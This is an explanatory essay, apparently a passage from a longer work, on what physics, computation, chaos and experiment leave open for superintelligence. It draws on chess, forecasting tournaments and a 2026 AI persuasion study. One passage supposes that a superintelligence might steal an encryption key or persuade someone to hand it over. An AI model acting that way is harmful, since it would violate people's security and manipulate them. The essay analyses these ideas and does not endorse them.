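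Existing chips are far from this limit. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, does roughly 10^15 low-precision calculations a second on 700 watts, so a gigawatt would run about 1.4 million of them, which is 1.4 million brains' worth of computing. Landauer's limit is about 25,000 times higher than that, and it applies only to computers that erase information, which some designs could in principle avoid. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a kilogram of matter can't do more than about 5 × 10^50 operations a second. Nobody expects to build a computer that reaches this limit, because it would have to turn its whole mass into energy.

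The speed of light is a tighter bound, though mostly for very large machines. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres a second, so a signal takes around 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain. Light in a glass fibre covers 300 kilometres in that time, so a computer the size of a small country could exchange signals between its parts as quickly as a brain does. But distance would be a serious problem for a machine that thought a million times faster than a person. A signal takes about a tenth of a second to reach the other side of the Earth, and in that time the machine would do as much thinking as a person does in 28 hours. It would probably have to work as many separate minds that send each other messages.

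### Problems that outgrow any computer

For some problems, the only known methods that always find the best answer take exponentially longer as the problem grows. If each extra item doubles the work, a computer a billion times faster can handle only 30 more items in the same time. For example, modern encryption often uses a 256-bit key, and someone trying keys one by one would need about 2^255 attempts on average. Even if each attempt used only the energy needed to erase one bit, the search would take more than a trillion times the energy that the Sun will give off in its lifetime. A quantum computer could reduce the search to about 2^128 steps, which is still far too many to be practical.

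A superintelligence that wanted to read the message would look for another way. It might find a flaw in the encryption method, steal the key, or persuade someone to hand it over. Similarly, the problem of finding the shortest route through a set of places becomes exponentially harder in the worst case, but mathematicians found the provably shortest route through 85,900 points in 2006, and ordinary programs quickly find routes that are almost as short. The bound applies to solving every case perfectly, and people rarely need that. (The same is true of undecidability, which rules out only methods that work for every program.)

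*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) uses chess to argue that more searching soon stops helping. The study had Stockfish, a leading chess program, play itself to produce 100 positions, each 20 moves into a game. It then compared the moves Stockfish chose after shorter searches with its three best moves after examining 2^34 positions, which took about four hours. Stockfish was as likely to find one of those three moves after examining 2^23 positions as after 2^30, which is 128 times as many. Beyond about 2^19 positions, each doubling of the search changed its choice about 5% of the time.

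The study is good evidence that making one program search longer brings diminishing returns, but weak evidence that chess programs had little room to improve, because it used Stockfish's own evaluations as the standard. DeepMind's AlphaZero beat Stockfish by 155 wins to 6 in a match of 1,000 games, with the rest drawn, while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second. AlphaZero won because it evaluated positions better, an improvement that the study's method couldn't detect.

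### Chaos and the forecast horizon

In a chaotic system, a tiny error in measuring the present grows until the forecast is useless. If the error doubles every D days, starts at e and makes the forecast useless at size E, the forecast lasts

T = D × log₂(E/e)

days. Suppose that errors double every two days and that a superintelligence measures everything 1,000 times more accurately than people do. Since 1,000 is about 2^10, it gains ten doublings, or 20 days. Measurements a million times better would add 40 days, and a billion times better, 60.

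*Limits of the Technological Singularity* tests how much further ahead better measurements allow us to forecast, using a simple equation in which each second's value is the square of the last, minus 1.9. If the starting value is a position in metres, measured to within a ten-billionth of a metre, the forecast lasts 49 seconds. With measurements a million times more precise, it lasts 74 seconds. Even with measurements precise to the Planck length, which the paper treats as the smallest measurable length, the forecast lasts only about three times as long as the first. For one arrangement of three bodies moving under gravity, the same improvement in precision makes the forecast 5.6 times as long.

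Real weather has a harder limit, because small disturbances grow faster than large ones. In the standard theory of turbulence, halving an eddy's width cuts its turnover time to about 63%. If measuring eddies half as wide adds one day to a forecast, the next halving adds 0.63 of a day and the one after that 0.4, so the total gain never exceeds 2.7 days, however fine the measurements. The 2020 paper cites two studies that put the limit for local forecasts at 15 to 16 days, regardless of the amount of data. Forecasts are already useful for about ten days, so a superintelligence could extend them by less than a week.

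This is the tightest numerical bound, but it covers only day-to-day weather. Forecasters can predict some seasonal averages months ahead, and even in the simple equation the value is certain to stay between −2 and 2. Nobody has measured how quickly errors double in politics or economics. An early draft of *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* quotes the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who suggest imagining that the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had all been female. The twentieth century would have gone very differently, and no one in 1880 could have predicted how.

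An agent doesn't always need long forecasts, though. In the published version of that paper, Sotala agrees that no AI could make a single plan that allows for every possibility. But chess experts can't plan a whole game from the first move either, and they still beat novices by responding better to each new position. Chaos makes it impossible to follow a detailed ten-year plan without changing it, but it is much less of an obstacle to an agent that can revise its plan every minute.

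### Waiting for experiments

Kevin Kelly calls the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress "thinkism". In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, on his blog The Technium, he argues that nobody could learn how cells age just by reading all the research and thinking about it. Someone has to do experiments, which take time because cells grow at their own pace. Physicists a thousand times smarter would still need a particle collider. Simulations can help, but they run faster than reality only because they leave something out, and researchers have to check them against real experiments.

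Moderna settled on the design of its Covid vaccine within about two days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and American regulators authorised the vaccine that December. Manufacturing and testing took almost all of the eleven months in between, so a superintelligence that designed the same vaccine in a second would have saved about two days.

But the same case shows that waiting times can shrink. Vaccines had usually taken around ten years to develop, and in 2020 companies and governments cut most of that time by running stages at once and paying for factories before they had trial results. A superintelligence might also choose better experiments and need fewer of them. It would still need five years to learn what a drug does to people over five years, unless something measurable earlier reliably predicted the result.

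Sotala thinks the need for experiments would slow an AI less than Kelly suggests, because recorded data can provide feedback too. Chess players spend more time predicting the moves in published grandmaster games than playing opponents. An AI could similarly test its understanding of people against the enormous record of online conversations. Sotala expects AI to master mathematics and software security with little contact with the outside world, but thinks physics would probably need new experiments. AlphaFold, released after both men wrote, predicts in minutes the shape of a protein that might once have taken a laboratory months or years to determine, but DeepMind trained it on the results of decades of laboratory work.

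The bound varies greatly between fields. It is almost no help to a mathematician trying to forecast AI, but it does constrain medicine, where even excellent ideas take years to prove safe. It also limits how quickly AI can improve itself, since researchers have to wait for training runs to finish.

### How far people fall short of what is possible

None of these bounds tells us how far human ability is from the best possible. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala tries to estimate this gap from research on human expertise, which he divides into recognising patterns and mentally simulating what will happen.

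Klein found that people's mental simulations usually involve only about three causes and six steps, probably because working memory is limited. In one of his examples, a professor used inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate to predict fairly well how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism. Less sophisticated experts could name only the first two and produced no simulation. The professor's main mistake was to expect the government to close unproductive factories more ruthlessly than it did. Adding that one factor might have improved the forecast considerably, and a computer can keep track of thousands of factors.

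Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared error of probability forecasts, so lower is better. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 0.5, the early draft reports that superforecasters scored 0.25 after the first year, compared with 0.37 for the other participants. They were also more accurate about events 300 days away than the others were about events 100 days away. At least some of them spent only a few hours a day on their forecasts, so they probably didn't consider vastly more possibilities than everyone else. Sotala infers that a modest increase in how much a mind can consider may greatly improve its predictions.

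The tournaments show that most people forecast much worse than they could, but not that superforecasters do. For superintelligence, the relevant gap is between superforecasters and the best possible forecasts.

On pattern recognition, Sotala points out that how predictable something is depends partly on who is predicting it. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists had good theories. A program given only the Facebook pages people had "liked" described their personalities slightly more accurately than their friends did. An event that looks random to every human expert may therefore follow a pattern that nobody has noticed.

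He also argues that human intelligence probably didn't stop at the point where more of it would be useless. The width of the birth canal, the brain's need for energy and the slowness of neurons all limit it, regardless of how useful more intelligence would be. The benefits of more ability also show no sign of levelling off near the top of the human range. In a long American study of gifted children, 3.8% of the bottom quarter of the top 1% later earned patents, compared with 7.5% of the top quarter and 19% of a group selected as one in 10,000 in ability. Richer families and better universities might explain some of the difference.

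### The room above the best players

Games are the only area where people have seen machines far outperform the best humans for years. Magnus Carlsen's highest chess rating was 2,882, and the best programs are rated around 750 points higher. By the Elo formula, a player that far behind should draw about one game in 38 and lose the rest. The comparison is rough, because people and programs rarely play each other and their ratings come from separate pools. In Go, the top human player, Ke Jie, lost to the program Fine Art in January 2018 even though he started with two extra stones on the board. Professionals had studied Go for centuries, but their play was still not close to the best possible.

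In chess, too, more skill hardly matters beyond some point. When the best programs play each other from the normal starting position, nearly every game is a draw, probably because perfect play leads to one. A superintelligence might do no better against Stockfish than Stockfish does against itself. There was a lot of room to improve on human play, but machines seem to have used up most of it in about twenty years.

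Whether this applies outside games is much less certain. A program can simulate chess perfectly, play itself millions of times and learn immediately who won. Sotala notes that an AI can't practise diplomacy this way, because the people it simulated would behave only as it already expected. Poker is slightly closer to such problems than chess is, because it involves luck and hidden information. In 2019, the poker program Pluribus beat leading professionals over 10,000 hands, although it lost plenty of individual hands. Superhuman skill is therefore possible even when no player can be sure of the result, but poker still has fixed rules and quick feedback.

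### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think chess, where computers far outplay people, is an exception. In a 2025 essay that describes AI as a "normal technology", they argue that people are already close to the limit of performance in many important areas, and that the remaining error comes from chance. They offer two predictions that could prove them wrong. They predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.

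The role of chance is easy to calculate for a single forecast. If the best probability anyone could give is p and a forecaster says q, the forecaster's average Brier score, on the version of the scale that runs from 0 to 1, is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

If an event has probability p and a forecaster says f, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (f − p)², where lower is better. The first term is unavoidable and the second is the forecaster's error. If p is 30% and a person says 40%, they score 0.22 on average, while a perfect forecaster scores 0.21, so superintelligence would improve the score by only 0.01 here. The weak point of this argument is the assumption that p is the same for everyone. A forecaster who saw a pattern that people had missed might know that the chance was 5% in some cases and 80% in others, and would then score much better than 0.21.

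Tournament results from 2025 were mostly consistent with the forecasting prediction. On ForecastBench, a continuously updated test from the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters scored 0.081 that October and the best language model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. (Lower is better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25.) If the trend in the models' scores continued, they would catch up around November 2026, with an interval from December 2025 to January 2028. An AI system from the British company Mantic came eighth among more than 500 entrants in a Metaculus tournament in the summer of 2025, although professional forecasters still beat the bots comfortably in Metaculus's own comparisons.

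Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI forecasting to level off at about the accuracy of superforecasters, so AI reaching that level wouldn't refute them. The test is whether AI scores keep improving afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor would also need to specify how much help the human team may have. If the team can use the best AI, it can copy the AI's answers and never do worse, so the prediction can't fail.

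The persuasion results are harder for them to explain. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and elsewhere, with 18,978 conversations in total. In the first, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, then rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

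The researchers tried hard to find people who could win. They ran a tournament among 1,154 members of the public and invited roughly the best tenth to compete. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. These debaters chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and could win prizes of up to £1,000. In the second experiment, 43 of them returned after eight hours of coaching. During the coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their place.

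| Human persuaders | Change in agreement | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of the tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The AI changed people's agreement by about 13 points, and no individual did reliably better. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to the different groups of human persuaders. In the last experiment, AI raised more than three times as much real money for Save the Children as professional fundraisers did.

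The AI's advantage came from speed. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a typical reply of 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero. So the models probably did better because they could present far more information in the time available, not because they understood people better than a champion debater does. The AI would keep this advantage in practice, since nobody outside an experiment has to slow it down. The advantage would matter less in a face-to-face conversation, where people can talk much faster than they type.

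*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, says evidence has refuted, or soon will refute, both of their predictions. For persuasion, this depends on how one reads the prediction. Read literally, it is about getting people to act against their own interests, and the results don't refute it. Changing someone's view of a government policy doesn't do that, and few people who give a little money to Save the Children would say it harmed them. But at least for text conversations, the results don't fit the broader idea behind the prediction, that trained people are already about as persuasive as anyone can be.

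### Whether one system could exceed people at everything

Kelly argues that intelligence isn't a single quantity. His view still allows for a system that outperforms people at every kind of thinking that matters, but he doubts that any one system will. He points out that machines can lift more, run faster and cut more precisely than people, yet after two centuries of industry no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. He expects AI to develop in the same way. He also questions the assumption that the limit of intelligence is far above people, since it could be slightly above the human level or even at it. But machines have beaten the best human players at some games, and neurons are slow, which are both reasons to doubt that people are at the limit in every kind of thinking.

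A system that beats people at one thing might not beat them at everything, but abilities are related. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, which is why Epoch AI can summarise their performance with a single index. This makes a system more likely to beat people at many things than it would be if abilities were unrelated. With an even chance on each of 20 unrelated abilities, it would beat people on all 20 about once in a million times. In comparing AI with physical machines, Kelly also overlooks how easily software can combine specialised parts. An AI system can, for example, pass a chess position to a chess program. His objection is a good reason to expect some abilities to lag for years, but a weaker reason to think they will never surpass people's.

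### What the bounds exclude

The bounds almost completely rule out some feats. No superintelligence will forecast the weather in London on a particular afternoon three months ahead, find a random 256-bit key by trying every possibility, or know for certain today what a new drug will do to patients over ten years. Nor will one foresee every move, as fictional masterminds do.

The known limits leave open much of what people hope or fear from superintelligence. Nothing in physics or mathematics is known to prevent a machine from surpassing the best humans in virtually every domain. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires it to surpass them greatly, which the known limits rule out in some areas, such as day-to-day weather forecasting, but not in most. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* concludes that such machines may be only slightly better than people at predicting and planning.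 Even if that is right, a small advantage can be enough to win a competition. The same paper estimates that a chess player who finds a better move 5% of the time, and never a worse one, will win 60% to 70% of games. A trader who can predict prices five seconds before everyone else can dominate a market.

The bounds are most useful for forecasts about a particular task. For example, a forecaster can get a reasonable minimum for how soon AI could cure a disease by adding up the time the necessary trials would take. There is no comparable calculation for whether AI could win an election or a war, because the result depends on how much better the AI is than its opponents, who may be performing far below the limit of what is possible.
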